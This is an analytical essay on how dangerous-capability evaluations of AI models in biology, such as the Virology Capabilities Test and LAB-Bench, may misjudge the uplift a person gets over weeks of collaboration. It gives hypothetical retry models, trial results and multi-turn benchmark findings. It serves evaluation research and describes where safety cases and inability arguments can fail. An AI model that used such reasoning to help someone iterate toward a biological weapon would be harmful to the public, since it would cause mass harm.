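# Weeks of human-AI collaboration and single-shot tests of dangerous capability

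## What short capability tests measure and what they leave out

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and some governments also run tests. In biology, chemistry and computer security, the main worry is misuse, because a model might let someone with modest training do harm that used to require a specialist. Testers can't let people attempt the harm, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that stand in for the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to complete them. If it can, they trigger some response, such as withholding the model.

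Most of these proxy tasks are short. A typical one in biology gives the model a description of a failed experiment, perhaps with a photograph, and asks what went wrong. The model answers once, and a program compares the answer with a key. A person attempting the real task could work with the model for weeks, describing each failure, trying what the model suggested, and returning when something else went wrong. Researchers disagree about whether scores on the short tests underestimate or overestimate what that person could achieve with the model's help.

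### The terms

Uplift means how much more a person can do with an AI model than a similar person can do with other available resources, usually the internet. Some organisations use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift, while the UK's AI safety institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to the change in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human user.

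In a single-shot probe, a model answers one prompt with no follow-up from a person. In a one-session agent task, the model works alone with tools on one task from start to finish. In ReproBAIT, for example, an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. The agent can take many steps and fix its own broken code, but nobody returns with new information from outside the session. In extended collaboration, a person and a model exchange messages repeatedly over days or weeks, and real-world results shape the next request.

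Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who use an AI model with a control group that works without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, notes that the control group usually keeps basic internet access, and that it is getting harder to keep AI out of this group because search engines now build it into their results. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition in which the model does the task with no human user, which gives a standalone model score. With all three results, a reader can tell whether the person contributed anything or just passed along the model's answer.

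A standalone score does not measure uplift, though people often read it that way. A model could answer 90% of a set of questions correctly and provide no uplift if anyone with a search engine could do the same.

### Three ways to state an effect

Researchers report uplift in three units, and the choice of unit can make the same result look large or small. The table gives invented results for three trials with 100 people in each group.

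| Invented trial | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Percentage-point difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, very hard task | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| B, hard task | 20 | 60 | 40 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| C, easier task | 60 | 90 | 30 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The percentage-point difference subtracts one success rate from the other. The risk ratio divides them, giving how many times as likely success was with AI. The odds ratio divides the odds, which are successes over failures. In trial B, the odds were 60/40 (1.5) with AI and 20/80 (0.25) without it, so the odds ratio is 6. Trials A and B have the same risk ratio, yet AI produced four extra successes in A and forty in B. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare but much larger when success is common, and anyone who then reads it as "times as likely" will overestimate the effect.

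*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.5 and a difference of some 12 percentage points. The effect is still large, but smaller than "4.16 times more accurate" suggests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, found that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a risk ratio of 0.79. That ratio is based on four people against five, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the ratio alone rules out very little.

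Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance because it makes tasks with different scoring methods comparable. The ratio works poorly at the ends of the scale. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, it is infinite, which they treat as a flag for a new capability. If the control arm does fairly well, a high ratio may be impossible. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, were puzzled by an Anthropic trial with an internet baseline of 25% and a danger threshold of five times that, which would seem to require a score of 125%.

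### Two biology tests

Ho and Berg reviewed eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found that the public biology tests developers reported most often included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and parts of a collection called LAB-Bench. Both are usually used as single-shot tests.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed VCT with the Center for AI Safety. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and the team removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each presents an experimental situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test excludes general molecular biology and a small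 amount of virology that its makers judged too hazardous.

In the format SecureBio recommends, the model sees a list of statements, between four and ten in Zhang and colleagues' description, and scores zero unless it picks every true one and no false ones. A random guess over four statements would succeed about one time in sixteen. For a human baseline, virologists answered questions matched to their declared specialities and averaged 22.1%. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants in such baselines get 15 to 30 minutes a question and can use any resource except AI models and their own colleagues.

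LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is broader and covers less hazardous material. Its multiple-choice questions cover recall from the scientific literature, reading figures and tables, searching databases, handling DNA sequences and planning cloning work. For ProtocolQA, the part most relevant to troubleshooting, FutureHouse altered or removed a step in published laboratory protocols, and the model must identify from the resulting failure what needs fixing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes another part, SeqQA, as containing 15 kinds of routine sequence problem.

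OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by turning 108 of its multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a baseline from 19 scientists with doctorates, whose median score was 42% and consensus score was 54%. Every model in the comparison scored below both. Ho and Berg think VCT is much more informative than ProtocolQA, because the errors in ProtocolQA are artificial and someone attempting the real procedure could look up the correct published version.

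The result that made VCT famous came in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the expert virologists on the questions matched to them. According to SecureBio, the first model to outscore the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight biology tests and found that o3 performed twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only VCT questions.

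Scores have kept rising since. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that mid-2026 model a score of about 54%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published in December 2026, gives OpenAI's newest model about 61%, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and above the expert baseline of 21.6%. The model did equally well on VCT-v2, a revision that leaves less room for shortcuts. These figures exclude questions the model refused, and the 61% comes from a variant with its biological filters switched off, so they describe ability rather than what a member of the public would get.

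SecureBio suggests that models outscore experts because each answer in the key is a consensus of several virologists. Individual virologists are poor at guessing that consensus, while a model that has absorbed papers, forums and patents from across the field is good at it. On this reading, consulting a high-scoring model is like asking many specialists at once, which would be valuable to someone stuck on a lab problem, provided that person knows how to ask the question.

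### Too low or too high?

Some researchers argue that short tests understate how much a model can help, because people can iterate. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone could talk to several models for hours, troubleshooting and refining a plan. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues more generally that a task the model completes sets a lower bound on its ability, and that real use may bring out much more. Time also helps in other ways. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that many people are slow to learn how to use a model well, and that outsiders may need months to build useful tools on top of it.

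The expert scores on VCT lend this view some support. Specialists working alone in one sitting answered only 22% of the questions in their own fields correctly, yet virology laboratories still get experiments to work. SecureBio's author, a virologist, recalls doing this by showing pictures of cells and pages of the lab notebook to one colleague after another and discussing the next step. If people with such low scores can succeed that way, a low one-shot score is weak evidence about the outcome of repeated attempts. The comparison is limited, though, because the question writers sought out hard problems, so 22% isn't the share of everyday problems a virologist can solve. Virologists also have trained hands and judgement that a model can't provide to its users.

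The opposing claim is that short tests overstate how much a model helps, because expert-written questions hide the difficulty of asking well and acting on the answer. The virologist who writes a VCT question has already noticed that something is wrong, chosen the details that matter and supplied a usable image, and the usual format includes the right answers among the options. A novice has to do the virologist's part, then judge the model's reply and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues criticise VCT and LAB-Bench for leaving out hands-on skill and tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing or watching, and written instructions convey poorly), and for not showing whether novices can get expert-level help from a model. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the eight-week trial, compares a benchmark score to memorising a driver's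 manual.

SecureBio concedes that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the same models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, which is where VCT starts. This seems a fair answer about whether beginners can ask the questions, but it doesn't address whether they can act on the answers. There is also evidence that poor prompting matters less with newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the eight-week trial and found that its mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do, so some of the novices' apparent weakness was due to the models they used.

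A single-shot test can understate what a person could do with a model, because it leaves out the gains from iteration. It can also overstate it, because people may use the model clumsily. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the user. A trained biologist loses little through clumsy use, so the test is more likely to understate what that person could do. It could easily overstate what a beginner could do.

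### The short test as a ceiling

Even if short tests predict real help badly, developers can still use them in one direction, to argue that a model that fails them cannot help with the real task. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets this out formally as an "inability argument". A red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone could cause harm with the model and designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage before it could carry out those strategies. The developer then shows that the model can't do these tasks, even after extra training aimed at them.

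For a proxy test to rule out a dangerous capability, Barnett and Thiergart write, a system that fails the proxy must be unable to succeed at the more complex dangerous task. A model may pass the test and still be useless for laboratory work, so, as Ho and Berg observe, a poor score is reassuring but a good one is "highly ambiguous". A quick test that can clearly rule out a dangerous capability is very useful to a developer with days or a few weeks between the end of training and release.

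METR says companies could until recently use below-expert scores on biology tests to help rule out risk, but most of these tests no longer support that inference. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so it applied stricter protections without having shown that the model was dangerous. Even Code World Model, which did no better on VCT than other open models, scored roughly level with the human experts. The inference still matters for weaker models, for other fields such as computer security, and whenever somebody writes a harder test that the leading models fail.

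A failed single-shot probe shows that the model's first answer was wrong. Treating that failure as evidence of a ceiling on the model's capability also requires assuming that the model would have stayed wrong after the person came back and reported what happened. If a model that misdiagnoses a failed experiment on Monday can get it right on Thursday, with two more results to go on, then passing the one-shot question is not necessary for being useful, and Barnett and Thiergart's condition that it be necessary fails.

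Failure on a single-shot test is closer to a real limit on what weeks of collaboration could achieve when repeated attempts are unlikely to correct the model's mistakes. Some models repeat the same mistake however often the user objects. Some attempts take weeks and use scarce material, so few can be made. A beginner may also be unable to tell bad advice from good advice badly carried out, and so give the model a misleading report. Otherwise, how quickly the odds of success improve depends on how much information each report gives the model and whether the model's errors are independent.

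The extra training that *Safety Cases* requires partly addresses the worry because it raises what the model can do unaided, but it doesn't give the model new results from the lab. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the inability argument to cyberattacks, asks that proxy tasks accurately reflect real-world conditions and says that experiments with real-world actors are the ideal way to calibrate the scores. A test with no returning user fits that standard poorly if the real attempt would have one. A developer could instead leave a margin by treating a model as possibly dangerous while it still scores well below the experts. But the size of that margin would have to come from trials in which people use the models, because it can't be worked out from a single-shot score.

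## How repeated attempts and feedback change the odds

Over several weeks a person can try a step, see it fail and try again. A short calculation illustrates how much retrying changes the chance of finishing a project, and how it changes the comparison between people who have an AI model and people who don't. The calculation doesn't come from a published study, and all its numbers are hypothetical.

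### A simple retry model

A project has *n* steps, and every step must succeed. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*. When an attempt fails, the person notices with probability *d* and can try again, up to *k* attempts in total. If the person doesn't notice, the work continues from a faulty result and the project fails. The chance of passing one step is then

*p* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᵏ⁻¹), where *r* = (1 − *p*) × *d*.

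Here *r* is the chance that an attempt fails and the person notices, both of which are needed for another attempt. The chance of finishing the project is the chance of completing one step, raised to the power *n*.

Suppose a task has five steps, with up to four attempts at each, and AI raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.5. A person with AI who notices half of all failures succeeds on the first attempt at a step 50% of the time. In another 25% of cases, the first attempt fails and the person notices. Half of the second attempts work, which adds 12.5 percentage points. The third and fourth attempts add about 4 points in total. The person therefore has a 66.4% chance of completing one step and a 12.9% chance of completing all five.

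| Chance of noticing a failure (*d*) | Success with AI | Success without AI | Percentage-point difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.24% | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 1.9% | 11 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 72% | 25% | 47 | 2.9 |

When nobody notices failures, only first attempts count, which is close to what a single-shot probe measures. If every failure is detected, the success rate is about 23 times higher with AI and about 104 times higher without it. The control arm also gets the extra weeks, and it gains more from retrying because people without AI fail more often. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it therefore falls from 12.9 to 2.9, while uplift in percentage points grows, from about 3 extra successes per 100 people to 47.

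The percentage points usually matter more for estimating harm, because they measure how many more people could succeed. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) defines one danger threshold as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science graduates who could complete the laboratory work.

The percentage-point gap doesn't keep growing, though. With perfect detection and ten attempts at each step, 99.5% of people with AI would finish, compared with 87% of people without it. Given enough attempts and reliable feedback, most people would finish without AI, so AI mainly saves them time.

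### Noticing failures matters more than the number of tries

If people notice only half of their failures, allowing unlimited attempts barely helps. Success with AI rises from 12.9% with four attempts per step to 13.2% with no limit, because nearly every failed project contains an error that nobody caught.

AI could change *d* as well as *p*. Suppose its suggestions are no better than what people find online, so *p* is 0.3 in both groups, but it helps its users recognise every failure while the control group notices only half. Then 25% of the AI group finish, compared with 1.9% of the control group, a ratio of 13. A test of the AI model's first answers would have shown no benefit. AI could also raise *p* and still leave its users less likely to finish. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.5 but the AI's mistakes are so plausible that users catch only half of them, while the control group catches all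 of its own, 13% of the AI group finish, compared with 25% of the control group.

There are some signs of this second pattern. *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article on AI and bioterrorism, quotes Joe Torres, who worked on the eight-week laboratory trial, as saying that the AI models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The article also reports that Anthropic's models often elaborated encouragingly on unworkable ideas that experts put to them. We can't determine *d* from either observation.

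Another published model, in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), also makes recovery the main factor. In it, an AI agent is in one of three states: clean, carrying an error it could still fix, or permanently failed. In the paper's illustration, a clean agent has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an agent carrying an error has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers from errors, and about 60% do if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

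The same study had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 68 of them, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. A program or agent flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically an agent made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the first one, so it got stuck again in a slightly different way. In the retry model, noticing a failure helps only if it leads to a different attempt. These figures don't measure how often agents recover, since the sample contains only failures. The annotations still need human review, and the runs involved no people.

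A person working with an AI model may have a better chance of succeeding, because real-world results can show that something is wrong. This helps more when the results are clear. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the newer agents of early 2025 adapted to their mistakes much better than an older model, which tended to repeat failed actions, but still struggled without clear feedback. Today's agents are probably better both at adapting to mistakes and at working without clear feedback.

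Even a good check misses some errors. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems correct answers were rare, so a user would need some way to recognise them. Users can test computer code, but *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that wrong code sometimes passes the tests. This happens more often in later attempts, because the easy tasks are already solved and the hard ones produce more false passes. When wrong answers were penalised, further attempts soon stopped helping and then made results worse.

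A beginner who has no way to test an answer might ask the AI model to check it again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a constructed example in which many checks work less well than one. In the example, 40% of the answers are right, and the checker accepts some of the wrong ones three times out of four. After one check, 56% of the accepted answers are right. After a majority vote over many checks, only 50% are, because the vote accepts every wrong answer that the checker usually accepts.

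### What happens when the assumptions fail

The retry model assumes that attempts are independent and have the same odds of success, that failures are detected immediately, and that nobody learns from earlier attempts. The next table starts with perfect detection and four attempts per step, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Success with AI | Success without AI | Percentage-point difference | Ratio |
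|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 72% | 25% | 47 | 2.9 |
| Each step has a 1-in-4 chance of failing on every attempt (average *p* unchanged) | 22% | 12% | 10 | 1.9 |
| Nobody can pass one of the steps | 0% | 0% | 0 | undefined |
| Failures show only at the end, with four runs of the whole project | 12% | 1.0% | 11 | 12.3 |
| Two attempts per step | 24% | 3.5% | 20 | 6.9 |
| *p* rises by 0.1 with each new attempt | 94% | 64% | 30 | 1.5 |

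**Recurring errors.** In the second row, people with AI still succeed on half of their first attempts, so a single-shot probe would give the same score as before. But a quarter of the time the AI model's advice on a step is wrong however often the person asks, and success falls from 72% to 22%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that if repeated tries share a hidden cause, the chance that at least one succeeds is never higher than for independent tries with the same average success rate, and is lower whenever that cause affects the odds.

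Real AI models do seem to repeat their successes and failures on a given task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on software tasks, in which each agent attempts the same task several times. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, they found that 83% of these sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. This suggests that plain repetition adds less than the retry model assumes. Because each run started from scratch, the result doesn't show what happens when a person comes back with new information.

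A failed attempt can also make the next one less likely to work. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that drop may reflect harder tasks. They also cite an experiment that avoids this problem, where a model's later answers became less accurate after wrong outputs were inserted into its history. A long conversation full of failed suggestions might have the same effect.

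Consulting a second AI model is of limited help because models often fail on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. A user who treats agreement as confirmation will therefore often be reassured by a shared mistake. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems on a mathematics test, though this figure rests on only 17 problems. If a task had five steps, each with a 5.2% chance that every available model would fail, even a user who always knew which model to trust would finish at most 77% of the time. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, every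 tested model failed the same 12.7%, which would lower the limit to 51%.

If one of the five steps is impossible, neither group finishes, and a trial that counted only finished projects would find no uplift, even if AI had raised the chance of passing the other four steps from 33% to 77%. Many of the biology experts Righetti interviewed about this said that no single technical step currently blocks every attempt, and that removing one wouldn't make success certain. Their answers fit a model with several difficult steps better than one with a single impossible step.

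A step can also partly succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models each stage of an attack as either a success or a failure, but calls this a strong assumption because partial success at one stage can change the odds at a later one.

Some mistakes stay hidden until the end, when the person has to start again from the first step. In that row of the table, the person still detects every mistake, but success with AI drops from 72% to 12%. The ratio rises back to 12.3, close to its value when no mistakes are detected. A project with slow feedback therefore looks more like the short test, even if it lasts for months.

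Scarce supplies, money or time reduce *k*. Cutting *k* from four to two lowers the control arm's completion rate by a larger proportion than the AI arm's, so the ratio between them rises even though both groups do worse. AI might also let its users make more attempts in the same period by reducing the time they spend planning and searching. If *p* stayed at 0.3 in both groups but AI users managed four attempts per step and the others two, 25% of AI users and 3.5% of the others would finish.

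In the last row of the table, both groups get better with practice, and the ratio shrinks to 1.5. If only the control arm learned from its mistakes, while AI users followed instructions without understanding them, 72% of AI users and 64% of the control arm would finish, and most of the advantage would be gone. If the AI model taught its users well and the control arm learned nothing, the figures would be 94% and 25%.

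**Steps that affect each other.** The retry model multiplies the chances of success at separate steps. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) used the same logic for agents working alone. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that this can't be determined from the data, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, and in each one, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same opening steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. If something similar holds in practical projects, testing a step in isolation overstates how well the AI model will do on that step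 within a long project.

### Tacit knowledge and the missing mentor

The argument over tacit knowledge is largely about whether a beginner can carry out a step and tell when it has gone wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that such programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much the sponsors spend.

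Her later essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet weapon designed at one institute and produced at a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant received extensive written instructions and samples, but production took five years. Staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years of experiments. The final product differed from the original design.

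She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Individuals have personal skills, some of them unconscious, which others learn by working alongside them for a long time. Teams have shared knowledge that no single member fully holds and that tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have work habits that help or hinder learning. Secret programmes usually start with little expertise, and their precautions against discovery make learning harder.

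These points affect every part of the retry model. Hands-on practice raises *p*, trained observation raises *d*, and secrecy and difficult supply reduce *k*. Her main objection about AI concerns *d*. Users without enough knowledge of the field can't tell whether the advice is right, and even perfect instructions don't give them laboratory skill or the judgement to adapt a method to local conditions. Experts can judge the advice better, but they still have to test it. A mentor in the room also sees mistakes that the learner wouldn't think to mention, whereas an AI adviser usually receives only what the user types or photographs.

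Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They discuss someone without formal training who completed complex technical work, and past efforts to write down difficult laboratory procedures. From these they identify "elements of success" that AI models can describe in words. Righetti's report leaves the question more open. It describes the necessary skills as hard but not impossible for science graduates to acquire, and notes that sources disagree about how hard. It also describes a possible future "AI Lab Coach" that teaches specialised skills and helps with failed experiments.

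Neither kind of historical case is conclusive. A person who succeeded without a mentor shows that the barrier isn't absolute, but we don't know how many others tried and failed. The staff at the Soviet plant were trying to reproduce an industrial process, a much larger job than passing one laboratory step, and they had no adviser they could question every day. They also succeeded eventually, after years of trial and error and visits from experts.

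Written instructions alone seem unlikely to decide the outcome. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, a blog essay, points out that published protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades, and that AI has mainly made them quicker to find. It is harder to say whether an interactive adviser can raise *d* for someone who can't judge its advice. That seems plausible when results are quick and clear, because a beginner can try a suggestion and see the next day whether it worked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is much stronger when a result is ambiguous or comes weeks later, because the beginner then has to ask the AI model what the result means, and a mistaken explanation can hide the original error.

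### When a short test still sets a ceiling

The retry model also shows when a developer can safely conclude from a failed short test that the AI can't help. A project can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest required step. If each attempt at that step works with probability *p* and the person gets *k* attempts, the chance of passing it is at most *k* × *p*, however good the person is at spotting failures. With a 1% chance per attempt and four attempts, the whole project has at most a 4% chance of success. With 100 attempts and perfect detection of failures, the chance of passing that step rises to 63%. Low scores are therefore more reassuring for laboratory work in which each attempt takes weeks than for computer tasks that a person can retry in seconds.

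The same reasoning shows how large a safety margin might have to be. Suppose a developer wants a five-step project to have less than a 1% chance of success. If nobody notices failures, *p* has to stay below 40% at each step. With perfect detection, the limit falls to 12% if the person gets four attempts at each step, and to 5% if they get ten. The developer can't tell from the test score which limit applies, because that depends on how visible the failures are and how many attempts the person can make.

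These limits also assume that feedback doesn't raise *p*. The ceiling is safer if the AI model repeats its errors, which developers can check by asking each question many times. A score of 5% might mean that the model always answers one question in twenty correctly and never gets the rest, so asking again doesn't help. Or it might mean that the model gets every question right once in twenty tries, so a persistent user who can recognise a right answer will eventually get one.

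The test also has to cover diagnosis, because an AI model could fail at planning a step and still be good at explaining why an attempt went wrong. In the retry model, such explanations were enough to make success 13 times as likely. A ceiling argument therefore holds only if the AI model scores low on both diagnosis and planning, and if the person can't avoid the failed task or complete it with other resources. Otherwise the person can get past that task, and the AI model could still help with the rest of the project.

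## Whether models do better when information and feedback arrive over many turns

In the retry model, the quality of the AI model's advice is fixed, but a long conversation can change that quality. A person who comes back with results gives the AI model facts it couldn't have had at the start. But the AI model also has to piece the problem together from many messages, some of which contain its own mistakes, and experiments suggest that AI models are surprisingly bad at this.

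### Splitting one request across several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took tasks that models usually solve from one complete prompt and split each prompt into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how much profit Josh made by buying, repairing and selling a house. In the split version, the user first asks for the profit, then gives the purchase price, the repair bill and the rise in value in separate messages. Another AI model played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn and choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation so far. The researchers first released the results in May 2025, so the models they tested date from then or earlier.

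The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of documents. The team tested 15 models, from the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 90 to 120 prompts per task. Each model attempted each version of a prompt ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

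On average, models lost 39% of their original score when the prompt was split over several turns. GPT-4.1 fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 97% to 73% on Python. Little of the drop was due to rewording, because models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list. The scoring even favoured the split version, since a model got credit for its best answer at any turn.

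Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues defined a model's aptitude on each prompt as its 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, roughly its score on a good run, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the prompt lowered aptitude by about 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. GPT-4.1's score on a good run fell from 82 to 71 out of 100, while its score on a bad run fell from 68 to 24.

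The bad runs tended to go wrong early, when models answered before they had all the information. They guessed the missing details and built on the wrong guesses. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Repeating all the earlier information at every turn helped, but scores stayed below those for a single prompt. The team advises users to start a new conversation and put everything into one message. Someone with weeks to spend can easily do that, and a fresh start has a good chance of going better because models still solve most of these tasks on a good run.

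Both versions of each task contain the same information, so only the extra attempts could have helped models do better on the split version. The simulated user also never tries an answer and reports what happened. The experiment is therefore more like a person describing a problem bit by bit than one returning from a laboratory with a result. It does add to the case that single-shot probes overstate how much models help, since experts write complete prompts for the probes and many users won't. Laban and colleagues expect performance to drop more with real people, who are less orderly than their simulated user.

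### Newer models

The loss has shrunk in newer models, though unevenly. Laban's team repeated the tests in early 2026 on GPT-5 and later models and found a loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. In a separate rerun for *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5. The much older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

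Results vary widely between the tasks behind these averages. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results from *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reused four of Laban's tasks. The GPT-5.5 results come from *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which used other problems and held back information on only two occasions.

| Model | Task | One complete prompt | Information in pieces |
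|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | School maths | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Python functions | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Database queries | 94% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Commands to software | 87% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | School maths | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | Database queries | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | Finding facts by search | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | Repairing software | 86% | 80% |

The problem has nearly disappeared for Luna on Python, but Luna still loses more than half its score on database queries, where GPT-5.5 loses only 4 points. On Laban's split database task, GPT-4o scored 42% in 2025, and Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 43% and 42% in 2026. It would be odd for such different models to be equally bad at this, so how the test reveals or scores the pieces may partly explain the low scores.

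Real projects also include changes of plan. Chen and colleagues had the simulated user suggest a change and then reject it, which should leave the answer unchanged. Across eight models, the average score fell from 55% to 47%. In one problem, a worker earns $0.80 per task. The user proposed $0.90 and then dropped the idea, but Luna used $0.90. After four such proposals and rejections, the scores of four models had fallen by 21 points on average. Weeks of troubleshooting would leave many abandoned ideas in a conversation, so this weakness could matter more in a long project than in a short test.

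Tack and colleagues went further and made the user reveal details, revise them and switch between related tasks, six changes in all. GPT-5.5's score on maths fell from 99% to 80.5%. Switching tasks lowered scores the most. Results varied widely on software repair, which was tested with only 50 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86% to 84%, while GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero because it easily used up its allowance of tool calls. Restating the user's full current request at every turn recovered much of the loss. On database queries after a task switch, it raised GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a single prompt.

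A model's own earlier replies cause some of its failures in multi-turn conversations. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the wrong answers but made 15% of the right ones wrong. It helped most on tasks that involved commands to software and hurt results on Python tasks, probably because the earlier replies contained useful code, which a user who clears the history could also lose. Some of the changes may come from generating the answer a second time.

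Real users' conversations show a similar decline. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which tested models on medical questions and follow-ups from real patients, reports that GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next. The follow-up questions may be harder, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the multi-turn format.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), small open models learned from their own answers to complete prompts, which largely closed the gap caused by missing information. None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the losses for today's leading models may be smaller.

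### Long conversations and memory

Most of the conversations in Laban's experiment fitted within 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 6,000 words. Weeks of work would produce far more text, and long inputs cause separate problems. *Context Rot* (2025), by the software company Chroma, reports that 18 models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Newer models accept much longer inputs, up to a million tokens in some cases, but don't necessarily use them well. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey on a personal website, reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy declines beyond 256,000 tokens.

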